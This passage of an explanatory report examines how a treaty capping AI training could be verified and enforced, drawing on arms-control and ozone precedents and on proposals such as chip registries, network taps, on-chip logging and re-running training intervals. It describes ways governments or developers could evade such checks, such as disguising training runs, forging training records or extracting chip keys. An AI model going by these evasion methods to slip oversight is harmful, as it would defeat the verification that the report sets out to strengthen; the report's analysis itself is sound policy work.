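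The accord is a domestic commitment by American companies, not an agreement between governments. If it works, it could help negotiators of an international agreement by showing that outsiders can examine an AI developer without exposing its secrets, and by identifying which methods find real problems.

Companies' record of keeping voluntary commitments could not show that states would keep similar promises to each other. Washington can pressure its own companies with orders like the one that suspended Fable 5, but nobody can do that to Washington or Beijing. China would also have little reason to trust a report that OpenAI's chosen auditor delivers to OpenAI's board. It would want to see the evidence itself or have a say in who does.

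### From promises to law

The best defence of voluntary commitments is that legislators can later make them compulsory, as California did with safety frameworks. Its law, SB 53, allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework. In the EU, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires them to give regulators a framework that meets set criteria.

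The law appears to have improved the frameworks in turn. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The law has also filled gaps. OpenAI told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents. SB 53 requires developers to report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

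Writing a voluntary promise into law can also preserve its weaknesses. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still unclear what counts as a violation under SB 53. If a company writes in its framework that it "may" pause, it can hardly violate the framework by not pausing, so the threat of a fine gives companies a reason to write vaguely. The $1 million fine is also small, since a company with revenue of $10 billion a year takes in that much in less than an hour.

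SB 53 lets each company decide how much danger, if any, would require it to stop. The leading developers have been weakening the part of their frameworks that sets this threshold.

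## What do earlier treaties show about sanctions and inspections?

Inspectors have caught several governments breaking arms treaties, but penalties have seldom made a determined government stop. Treaties that required less of their members, or helped them comply, have a better record. Scholars have argued since the 1990s about what to conclude from this, and both sides of the AI debate can cite scholars who support their position.

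### Help or punishment?

In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, American lawyers who had both served in government, argued that governments seldom break a treaty on purpose. They admitted that nobody can measure how often states keep their promises. For example, Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no obvious way to score that record.

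Some scholars assume that states tend to comply with treaties, since this fits how governments work. Officials have too little time to weigh the pros and cons of every rule again, so they usually follow the rules they have. States help write the treaties they join, often over many years, and can refuse to sign one that doesn't suit them. Most officials also feel some duty to obey the law.

When a state fell short of its treaty obligations, Chayes and Chayes looked first for innocent causes. Sometimes the wording is ambiguous. The 1972 US–Soviet treaty on missile defences required each side to put its early-warning radars on the "periphery" of its territory. The Soviets put some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, and it was debatable whether this broke the rule. Other states lack the capacity to comply. Four years after governments signed the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals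 that destroy the ozone layer, only about half the members had fully reported their use of those chemicals. Most of the others were developing countries without the expertise to collect the data. Some treaties also require economic changes that take years, so an early count of violations can mislead.

Sanctions solve none of these problems, and Chayes and Chayes considered them expensive, hard to organise and of doubtful value. They preferred clearer rules, technical and financial help, and more openness about what each state was doing.

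Chayes and Chayes also thought a treaty could survive some deliberate cheating. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a radar near Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border, in clear breach of the missile-defence treaty. American officials complained for years but never seriously considered leaving the treaty, and Moscow eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. Chayes and Chayes compared this tolerance to highway police ignoring drivers who go ten miles an hour over the limit. But Washington had also imposed a mild penalty by making progress on future arms agreements conditional on resolving the radar dispute.

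Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that states mostly comply with treaties but doubted the explanation given for it. Governments avoid treaties they expect to break, so a high rate of compliance may only show that most treaties are easy to keep. They compared this to a school board member who decides that orchestra rehearsals are a waste of money because her district cut them and its orchestras make no more mistakes at concerts than those in a district that kept them. She overlooks that orchestras with less practice choose easier music.

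Downs and colleagues call a treaty "deep" if it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it. They modelled two countries that each charge 100% tariffs and agree to cut them. Each gains from the other's cut, but would gain more for a while by secretly keeping its own tariffs high. If one cheats, the other can raise its tariffs again for a number of periods. Two periods of punishment are enough to deter cheating on a 5% cut. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the deal. Even a permanent return to high tariffs cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37%. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, but they illustrate that some agreements are too deep for the available punishments to enforce.

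Earlier treaties partly support this argument. SALT II, an arms treaty of 1979, would have let the superpowers' nuclear arsenals grow by 50–70%, so it was easy to keep. Trade rules became deeper in the 1990s, and their enforcement became stricter. A country that lost a trade dispute could once block the ruling, but in the new World Trade Organization only a unanimous vote could. Some violations are also hard to blame on a lack of capacity. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, Japan and Italy each built a cruiser about 20% bigger than announced.

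Both schools cite oil tankers as evidence. From 1954 to 1978 an international rule limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, and tankers discharged between three and thirty times the limit. Governments then required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, so that it would not mix with oil. Although the tanks were expensive, almost every owner complied. Inspectors can check a tank in port far more easily than a discharge in mid-ocean, which fits the case for openness. But port officials could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost the owner about $20,000 a day, and they could do so without an international meeting.

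A cap on AI training would be a deep agreement, because the leading developers would otherwise keep building larger models. The good record of easier treaties is therefore poor evidence that states would comply with a cap. Even in environmental law, the innocent causes that Chayes and Chayes describe do not explain every violation. Some European governments missed their targets under the 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution, although the targets were clear and the governments had about a decade to meet them.

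Penalties would not necessarily make a deep agreement work. Downs and colleagues concede that new technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. They also struggle to explain the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a class of American and Soviet missiles without any penalty clause. They discount it because the Soviet system was collapsing, but the Soviet Union lasted another four years.

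### A review of 224 studies

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022), a large statistical review, offers broader evidence. It collected 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties, drawn from 24,096 records in 11 databases, as Steven Hoffman recounts in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only 82 of the studies gave enough detail for the team to combine their results, and the analysis covered 53 of the world's more than 250,000 treaties.

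A treaty counted as effective if the outcome it was meant to change moved in the intended direction, for instance if trade rose or child labour fell. A treaty can fail this test even when its members comply with it. Chayes and Chayes mention the whaling convention, whose members kept to their quotas while the whale population crashed, because the quotas were too high.

By this test, only treaties on trade and finance consistently worked. Hoffman and colleagues found no measurable benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst result, as joining it was associated with more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties to gain diplomatic credit, knowing that little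 will happen if they ignore them.

Advocates of enforcement can point to the review's finding that, outside trade and finance, an enforcement mechanism was the only treaty design feature associated with better results. Mathieu Poirier, one of the researchers, defines such a mechanism in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* as a specific sanction or consequence that a court, committee or other legal authority can deliver. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement mechanisms. The team planned the comparison of design features before seeing the results and included it in their published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*.

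However, governments may accept penalties only in treaties they already intend to keep, in which case the penalties would accompany success without causing it. Another of the review's findings makes this more plausible. The effects were largest when researchers measured them from a treaty's signing, much smaller from ratification, and absent from its entry into force. A court or committee can hardly punish anyone under a treaty that is not yet in force. Poirier thinks the negotiations themselves, with their publicity and contact between governments, may matter more than later legal enforcement. That supports the case for dialogue, although the review also found that treaties negotiated through UN agencies had no measurable effect, and that smaller groups of countries did better.

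The review is weakest on security, the field closest to limits on AI. It left out treaties between only two countries, which excludes most US–Soviet arms control. Researchers have examined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty closely, but the 13 quantitative studies cited in CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* have varying results. Nearly every country belongs to the treaty, so there are few non-members to compare with members, and a study that finds no effect may have missed one. The review's finding about oversight, which draws on fields as different as fishing and human rights, is also weak evidence about arms inspectors, and individual cases are more useful for judging them.

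| Case | What others could check | Penalty | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq before 1991 | Nuclear sites it had declared | None until it lost a war | It ran a secret weapons programme; inspectors dismantled it after the war |
| North Korea | Declared sites; it refused access to two others in 1993 | UN sanctions, but only from 2006 | It left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006 |
| Iran | Declared sites, with much wider access under a 2015 deal | UN and national sanctions, later air strikes | It largely kept the 2015 limits until after the United States left the deal |
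| Chemical Weapons Convention | Declared stockpiles and chemical plants | Loss of voting rights; sanctions by individual countries | Members destroyed their declared stockpiles, but Syria went on using chemical weapons |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Almost nothing | None specified; members can complain to the Security Council | The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme |
| Montreal Protocol | National reports, and the atmosphere itself | Trade restrictions and loss of aid | Countries phased out nearly all the chemicals |

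### Nuclear inspectors and three governments

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measure a country's declared nuclear material and use cameras and seals to detect whether any goes missing. If the agency's board finds a breach, it can report the country to the UN Security Council. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* points out that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. Only North Korea left in the treaty's first 50 years. But India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons and never joined, and Downs and colleagues would expect countries that planned to break the rules to stay out.

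Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors visited its declared sites throughout the 1980s but missed a weapons programme partly housed in other buildings at the same complex. They discovered its extent only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council gave them broad powers to search and destroy. Chayes and Chayes cite Iraq's purchases of equipment from American, West German and other firms as evidence that even capable governments struggle to control exports. The International Atomic Energy Agency then drew up an additional agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared sites, but each country chooses whether to accept it.

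In 1992, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency took samples showing that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. When the agency asked to see two suspected waste sites the next year, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Just before this, Chayes and Chayes had used North Korea as an example of pressure that worked, because it had finally let inspectors in.

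In 1994 the United States offered North Korea fuel oil and two power reactors in return for freezing its plutonium programme, and North Korea produced no plutonium for about eight years. The deal collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. UN sanctions began only after North Korea's first nuclear test, and they have not reversed its nuclear programme. The aid deal restrained North Korea more than the sanctions did, but the sanctions came too late for a fair comparison.

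Sanctions give a government a reason to comply only if it expects them to be lifted once it complies. Years of sanctions helped bring Iran to the 2015 nuclear deal, in which it accepted tight limits on enrichment and unusually thorough inspections in return for sanctions relief. Inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions anyway, and Iran began exceeding the limits the following year. After Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors.

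Threats have worked better against governments that depended on the country making them. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon plants that could have produced plutonium for bombs. Both relied on American protection and gave in before they had a weapon.

### Chemical and biological weapons

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its inspectors watched members destroy their declared stockpiles, and the United States was the last to finish, in 2023. They also routinely inspect commercial chemical plants. Members can request a challenge inspection of an undeclared site, and MIRI modelled its own challenge inspections on this provision, but no member has requested one since the convention took effect in 1997.

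Syria gave members of the Chemical Weapons Convention plenty of reason to request a challenge inspection. It joined in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Investigators later blamed its government for further attacks, including one with sarin in 2017 that killed dozens of people. A challenge inspection might have exposed what Syria had kept back. But the accuser would have had to reveal some of its intelligence, risk embarrassment if the inspectors found nothing, and confront Russia, which was protecting Syria at the Security Council. Members settled for investigations of the attacks themselves and, in 2021, the light penalty of suspending Syria's voting rights.

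The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans a whole class of weapons but created no inspectorate. A member that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where five countries have a veto. The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and soon greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them in supposedly civilian institutes. When anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president admitted the leak in 1992. Negotiators spent years on an inspection system until the United States rejected their draft in 2001.

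This is a strong case against relying on a binding rule alone, but *Our WMD treaties are working*, a review of the main agreements on weapons of mass destruction, concludes that they have helped curb the spread and use of such weapons, some more than others. Many governments had little military use for biological weapons, which are hard to aim and can infect the attacker's own side. Those governments would probably have kept their promise with or without inspectors, so their compliance is weak evidence of how governments would treat a technology that armies badly want.

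### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol, the usual example of a treaty that worked, has phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances, according to Earth.Org's *Lessons for COP30 3 Reasons Why Environmental Treaties Consistently Fail*. Governments began in 1985 with a convention that committed them to little more than research. In 1987 they agreed to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans, and in 1990 they agreed to stop using them.

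The Montreal Protocol combined trade restrictions with financial aid. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside the treaty, so an outsider risked losing both supplies and customers. A fund paid developing countries' extra costs. Members used both measures with Russia after it announced in 1995 that it could not meet its deadline. They restricted its exports of the chemicals, donors paid to close its factories, and production stopped at the end of 2000.

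In 1996, Downs and colleagues considered the Montreal Protocol shallow, citing economists who thought it mainly recorded cuts that polluters were already prepared to make. Rich countries did find it easy to comply, because companies soon had substitutes to sell. But developing countries did not have to give up CFCs completely until 2010, long after that assessment. The later stages required more of countries than the first had, and the fund that helped developing countries comply mattered most in those stages.

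Atmospheric scientists also caught a violation that no government had reported. In 2018 they announced that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising for several years. Using data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan, they traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions soon fell. Because the evidence came from published measurements, no rival government had to risk making the first accusation.

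### Inspections without an accuser

A June 2026 proposal from Uppsala University in Sweden would apply a similar idea to AI. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari asked what inspections an AI treaty would need, setting aside whether governments would ever sign one. They drew on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015.

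In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time and used an international body's inspectors in 5% of cases. Agreements among many countries used an international body's inspectors in about 47% of cases. These bodies also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and sensors, eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that an AI treaty with many members would need a new inspectorate, organised like the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons but built around continuous monitoring. They model the monitoring on the nuclear test-ban organisation, which has a worldwide network of 337 facilities.

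The AI network proposed by Andersson Sundén and colleagues would collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, along with whatever information developers volunteered. Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely, and other sites when a member asked or the data looked wrong. A sufficiently strange pattern of computing would automatically trigger a challenge inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that members do not demand challenge inspections when the violator has a powerful ally, so the system cannot depend on members being willing to accuse each other.

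This is a good answer to the problem in Syria. It goes further than the test-ban treaty, which is not in force and would require a government to request an inspection and win the votes of at least 30 of 51 council members. If neither the United States nor China could block the trigger, it would also improve on MIRI's draft, which lets either country block any inspection.

But somebody has to decide what counts as an anomaly, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave that for later work. Suppose, for illustration, that the network checks 1,000 data centres every month and wrongly flags 1% of them each time. Inspectors would make 120 unnecessary visits a year to highly secretive companies. A higher threshold would reduce these visits but miss more violations. Governments would argue about the threshold instead of about each inspection, which may still be an improvement because they could have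 that argument before anyone was under suspicion.

An automatic trigger also cannot force a country to admit inspectors. In 1993 the IAEA asked North Korea for access on the basis of its own analysis, with help from American satellite pictures, and North Korea still refused. After such a refusal, the other members would have to decide how to respond, a question the American strategist Fred Iklé raised in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?" The Uppsala proposal covers only detection, not the response.

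### How well do the precedents fit AI?

Nuclear inspections are the closest precedent for controls on AI hardware. Enriching uranium and training a large model both require specialised equipment from a few suppliers, and both have civilian uses. But plutonium and uranium leave traces, which exposed North Korea years later. Inspectors can't tell a chip that finished a forbidden training run last month from any other chip unless somebody kept a record of what it did.

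Andersson Sundén and colleagues see a bigger gap between AI and chemical weapons, because sarin has no civilian use while the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. They slightly overstate the contrast, since the OPCW also inspects factories whose ordinary products could be used to make weapons. But a chemist can identify sarin in a sample, and nobody has an equally reliable test for a dangerous model. The chemical inspectors' 1997 rulebook also remains largely usable, whereas AI changes substantially every 6 to 24 months. Hiring inspectors would be harder too, because international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

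For now, AI rules should be easier to verify than the ban on biological weapons, because a very large data centre is hard to disguise, whereas a weapons laboratory can pass for a vaccine factory. If the resources needed to develop AI shrink, as Miotti fears, verifying AI rules will become much more like verifying that ban.

The Montreal Protocol's mix of trade restrictions and aid could work for countries that import their chips. They could receive hardware and access to permitted models if they joined, and lose both if they cheated. Like other sanctions, this approach would have less effect on the United States and China. Those two countries would also have no equivalent of the substitutes that made CFCs easy to give up.

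Trade law is an even poorer guide, despite its good results in Hoffman and colleagues' review. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* explains that members of the World Trade Organization enforce its rules through reciprocity, since each can withdraw the concessions it has granted to a member that cheats. If China broke a cap on AI training, the United States could retaliate in kind only by training a forbidden system itself, and two such systems would be worse than one. Trade penalties also work because the country being punished still wants to trade next year, whereas a government that expected a decisive lead in AI might not care about future trade.

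The patience that Chayes and Chayes admired has the same limit. The United States could argue about Krasnoyarsk for years because one unfinished radar did not change the military balance. It could be as patient about a training run slightly over the cap, but not about an attempt to build superintelligence that might succeed within months.

The treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union are probably a better guide to an AI agreement between Washington and Beijing than universal treaties are, because neither superpower could count on an outside body to punish the other. Each complied partly so that the other would continue to. Under the INF Treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and monitored what left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty had scheduled. According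 to the United States, Russia began testing a banned missile in 2008. Washington spent years trying to persuade Moscow to comply again, then left the treaty in 2019.

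## How would inspectors check that limits on AI training are kept?

Inspectors would have to confirm that the AI chips in declared data centres do only what their owners say, and that nobody is using a large number of chips somewhere else. They cannot see a training run from outside the computers, so most proposed inspection schemes start with the hardware. Inspectors would track chips from the factory, gather them in known places and then work out what the chips had been used for.

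*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of checking: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors that measure power use and similar signals, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each could in principle verify compliance on its own, so if a government defeated one, the others could still catch it. But engineers have yet to build or properly test much of the technology.

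### How the limit changes the task

The number of chips that inspectors must find depends on how much training the agreement allows. The times in this table are based on the practical H100 speed given earlier, 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, and on the assumption that chips lose no speed when they work together.

| Proposed threshold | Who proposed it | Time for 1,000 H100s to reach it | Time for 100,000 H100s |
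|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | PauseAI | 9½ months | 3 days |
| 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Tolga Bilge | 2 years | 7 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | Anthony Aguirre | 79 years | 9½ months |

A high limit is much easier to check than a low one. A developer would need about 80,000 H100 chips, drawing at least 55 megawatts, to exceed Aguirre's limit within a year. Exceeding MIRI's limit in the same time would take only about 80 of these chips, which would cost around $2.5 million and fit in one room.

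This is why MIRI's draft requires monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. On the same assumptions, 16 chips would take 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP, the level above which developers must report a run and get approval for it, and about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Someone with a small private cluster could therefore break the reporting rule fairly easily, but would need years to break the ban. Scher and colleagues calculate shorter times, about a week and two years, because they assume that the chips use a faster, less precise number format and run at half their rated speed.

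Sixty-three groups of 16 chips could reach the banned amount of training in a month if they worked together without losing speed. The draft therefore forbids owners from networking small groups or moving them to avoid monitoring. It also limits further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download some of them. Governments cannot recall downloaded copies, but they could try to stop people from making them much more capable.

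### Following new chips

The easiest time to start tracking a chip is before it leaves the factory. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, whose title refers to a 2022 language model, Shavit (2023) set out a system that later designs build on. Every chip would have a permanent serial number, and an international directory would record its owner. Cameras would watch the important machines in each factory. If chips disappeared on the way to a buyer, whoever last held them would be responsible.

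In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips with features of 14 nanometres or smaller, the kind needed for efficient AI training. According to Scher and colleagues, TSMC makes most AI chips with one family of processes, which probably only two or three of its plants support. China has its own growing supply chain, so inspectors would need access there too.

Article VI of MIRI's draft would have inspectors monitor the production of logic chips and fast memory, then their testing, packaging and assembly into servers. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips and wait for approval. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, so that owners could not report working chips as broken and keep them.

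Members could normally buy chips from one another, but sales of chipmaking machines would need the approval of both the United States and China. Scher and colleagues treat the machines more strictly because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a country that built a chip industry as a member and then left could keep making new chips for much longer. Countries outside the agreement would normally get neither chips nor machines.

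*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 methods in April 2026 and rated each for readiness. It rated chip registries "near-term", meaning they need engineering work but no basic research. Analysts can already use customs records to spot unusual flows of chips through third countries.

### Finding the chips already sold

A registry of new AI chips would miss the millions that companies have already bought. New chips will eventually outnumber these, but that would not help much, because a forbidden project needs a certain number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the world's total.

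Article V gives each country 120 days to find and declare every cluster above the 16-chip limit, and requires an updated list at least every 90 days. Scher and colleagues expect governments to start with compulsory reporting and check the results against the sales records of chipmakers and distributors. Officials could also interview the technicians who install cooling equipment, and pay owners to hand over chips they no longer want. Foreign inspectors could spot-check the sales records. These should also show most government purchases, because even a secret programme probably bought its chips from an ordinary supplier.

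Sales records are less useful for finding smuggled chips. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. The Chinese authorities would have to find these chips through repair shops and informal dealers, and other countries would have to believe that they had tried.

Large data centres are easier to find than small ones. An H100 uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before any cooling, and satellites can detect the power lines and waste heat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. A government might also put a data centre in a building that already had a reason to use a lot of power, such as an aluminium smelter, so inspectors might have to visit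 every smelter.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would put more effort into tracking chips than into looking for secret data centres. They expect developers to get better at spreading one training run across several sites, each of which might have only 5,000 chips and attract little attention. Inspectors could begin at once by visiting declared sites, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave.

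A chip might later be able to prove its location without inspectors entering the building. A trusted server would send it a coded challenge and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from less than about 1,500 kilometres away, and timings from several servers would narrow down the area. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and that the system would cost less than $1 million over several years. However, each chip signs its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could answer from another place.

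### Gathering them in known sites

After the search, MIRI's draft would have countries move scattered chips into a manageable number of declared sites. Data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could generally stay where they were if their owners installed the monitoring equipment, but clusters of fewer than 1,000 would have to move. Owners would still own their chips and would use them remotely, much as customers use cloud computing.

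Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be able to reach any site within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. They also want AI chips kept in few places so that other countries could disable them quickly if a government broke the agreement. A government that fears an attack may dislike this because its chips would be easier to disable.

### Watching the declared sites

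Inspectors could count the chips in a building fairly easily, but the same chips can be used to answer customers' questions one day and train a forbidden model the next. Article VII of the draft allows a mixture of methods for telling these uses apart, including resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power and network measurements, on-chip mechanisms and re-running declared work. If none of these gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off.

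Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would remain legal under close supervision. Before starting, the developer would submit its code, data and an estimate of total compute. The American and Chinese inspectors would check that the run used only techniques on an agreed list before approving it. They could also ask for saved copies of the model during training, which would help them notice if a developer had found a way to get much more ability from the same compute.

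Limiting the connections between groups of chips is a relatively simple way to prevent large training runs. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other but a very slow link to the outside. The group could still answer questions, because a thousand-word answer is only a few kilobytes. In ordinary training, though, groups of chips must constantly exchange corrections to the model's weights. For a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, one full set of corrections is 200 gigabytes. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. The limit would have to become tighter as developers learned to train with less communication.

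Power use gives a rougher indication of AI training. Large training runs tend to draw a lot of power steadily for weeks, but so do climate simulations, and nobody has published a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use alone. Software that combines power readings with network traffic and measurements from the chips is more accurate. Ansari reports that such software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy in tests, but those tests involved cooperative users. Nobody has systematically measured how well it performs when an operator deliberately disguises the training.

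Inspectors could also use what researchers call compute accounting, which means estimating how much work a site's chips did in a month and checking whether the declared jobs account for all of it. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for declared jobs that ran suspiciously slowly and for chips that used more power than those jobs required. They admit that outside measurements are imprecise, so this method suits agreements that can tolerate a small amount of undeclared computing.

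The same percentage error matters more at a larger site. Suppose inspectors can account for 97% of a site's computing work, and the missing 3% went into one secret training run. At a site with 10,000 H100s, the run would reach about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in a month, less than a third of MIRI's limit. At a site with 100,000, it would reach about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the limit. Large sites are the easiest to find, but inspectors would need to measure their work much more precisely.

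Network taps would give a more direct view. These devices record a random sample of the data passing between chips, so that inspectors can compare it with what the declared job should produce. Engineers could add some versions to existing data centres, but to capture all the traffic they would have to redesign hardware that sits very close to the chips and that manufacturers often keep secret. Taps are also useless if the traffic is encrypted and the owner does not share the key. Baker and colleagues estimate that the most precise results might require a tap or sensor for every AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions. One sensor per rack of servers would be cheaper but would leave a larger margin of error.

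The data centre's owner would also have reason to worry, because a foreign device could be used for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides use the same simple, published design, take apart random samples and limit how much data each device can send out.

### Chips that report on themselves

Inspectors could learn more from on-chip mechanisms than from any outside measurement, because the chip handles the code and data directly. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved basic software. That software could keep a log of the chip's work and sign it with a secret key. The signed log might then prove that a model was trained on particular data, or that a training run stayed below the limit.

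A related feature, Confidential Computing, seals off part of a computer so that two parties can run an agreed program without seeing each other's data. The owner could supply a model and an inspector could supply a test, and only the result would come out. Nvidia built a version into the H100. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted the approach with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology.

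Checking on a hostile government is much harder than running a pilot between friendly parties. Manufacturers designed these features to protect cloud customers from one another, and an owner with a laboratory can attack the chip physically. According to Ansari, the current versions also do not work across many chips at once, while a leading training run uses thousands. Baker and colleagues add that researchers on small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of large companies, and that manufacturers often cannot repair a flaw in the hardware after they have sold it. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

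Some designs would add a security processor beside the AI chip, in a case that wipes its secrets if opened. Supporters call these Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees, or FlexHEGs. The processor could count FLOP, record which data the chip used, or stop the chip from joining a large cluster. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips. Ansari puts FlexHEGs among the methods that still need research and development, and uses an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms and another four years before enough chips have them. Much of the difference comes from those last four years, which would be shorter if engineers could fit the device to existing chips.

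Ansari also argues that on-chip mechanisms do not have to be unbreakable. Even a powerful government would struggle to open and alter thousands of chips one at a time, so it would be enough if tampering left marks that an inspector could find later. International nuclear inspectors use seals similarly. This standard looks achievable, but inspectors would still have to visit and examine the chips. It also gives little protection against a government that puts a hidden flaw into every chip at the factory.

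### Re-running part of the training

Shavit proposed a way to check a declared training run without repeating all of it:

1. At random moments, software built into each chip saves the part of the model that the chip is working on. It also stores a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the saved data.
2. The developer keeps a full record of the run, including the training data in order, the settings and complete copies of the model at regular intervals.
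3. Inspectors pick chips at random, read the hashes and ask the developer for the record that explains each one.
4. They take one saved copy of the model, train it on the data listed in the record, and see whether they get the next saved copy.

The two sets of weights will not match exactly, because small hardware errors build up even when the data and settings are the same. Inspectors would accept the record if the difference between them was below an agreed tolerance.

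If the developer saved 1,000 copies and inspectors re-ran ten of the intervals between those copies, they would use about 1% of the original compute. If the developer had invented a fifth of the intervals, and every invented one failed the test, the inspectors would have an 89% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

Because the developer would not want to hand over its data or model, the re-run would take place on a "trusted cluster", a small set of computers that both sides had examined and that had no outside connection. Inspectors would learn whether the record passed and whether the run followed the rules, and ideally nothing more.

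The method's main weakness is that an invented interval might pass the test. Shavit built on an earlier technique, proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues published in 2021 to help developers show that a model was theirs. Other researchers soon found ways to construct false records that passed. An arms-control inspector faces a harder problem than Jia and colleagues did, because a cheating government knows its model's true history. It may also be willing to use more compute to fake the record than it used to train the model.

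Shavit suggests several defences. Developers could be required to start every run from random weights produced by a known method, so that they could not present one long run as several short ones. They could file a hash of their data and settings before training, when they cannot yet know what the chips will save. Inspectors could also keep some of their tests secret. Filing the data in advance is hard for reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of its training data by trial and error. Three years after Shavit's paper, Ansari still rated the technique as needing research and development.

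Re-running also tests only the work that a developer has declared, so Baker and colleagues would combine it with compute accounting. The re-run shows whether a declared job took, say, 1,000 chips for a month, and the accounting shows whether the other chips were used for something else.

### How many chips would inspectors have to check?

Shavit's system depends on finding at least one chip that took part in a forbidden run. Suppose that a country has C chips and uses m of them for the run. The chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence is

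q = (m/C) × (1 − e^(−ft)),

where f is the average number of snapshots per chip per day and t is the length of the inspection period in days. The second factor is the chance that a chip in the run has saved at least one snapshot during the period. With a snapshot every ten days on average and a 30-day period, it is 95%. If inspectors check n chips, the chance that they miss the run is (1 − q)ⁿ. To have a 90% chance of catching a run that lasts a year, they must check about ln(0.1)/ln(1 − q) chips over that year.

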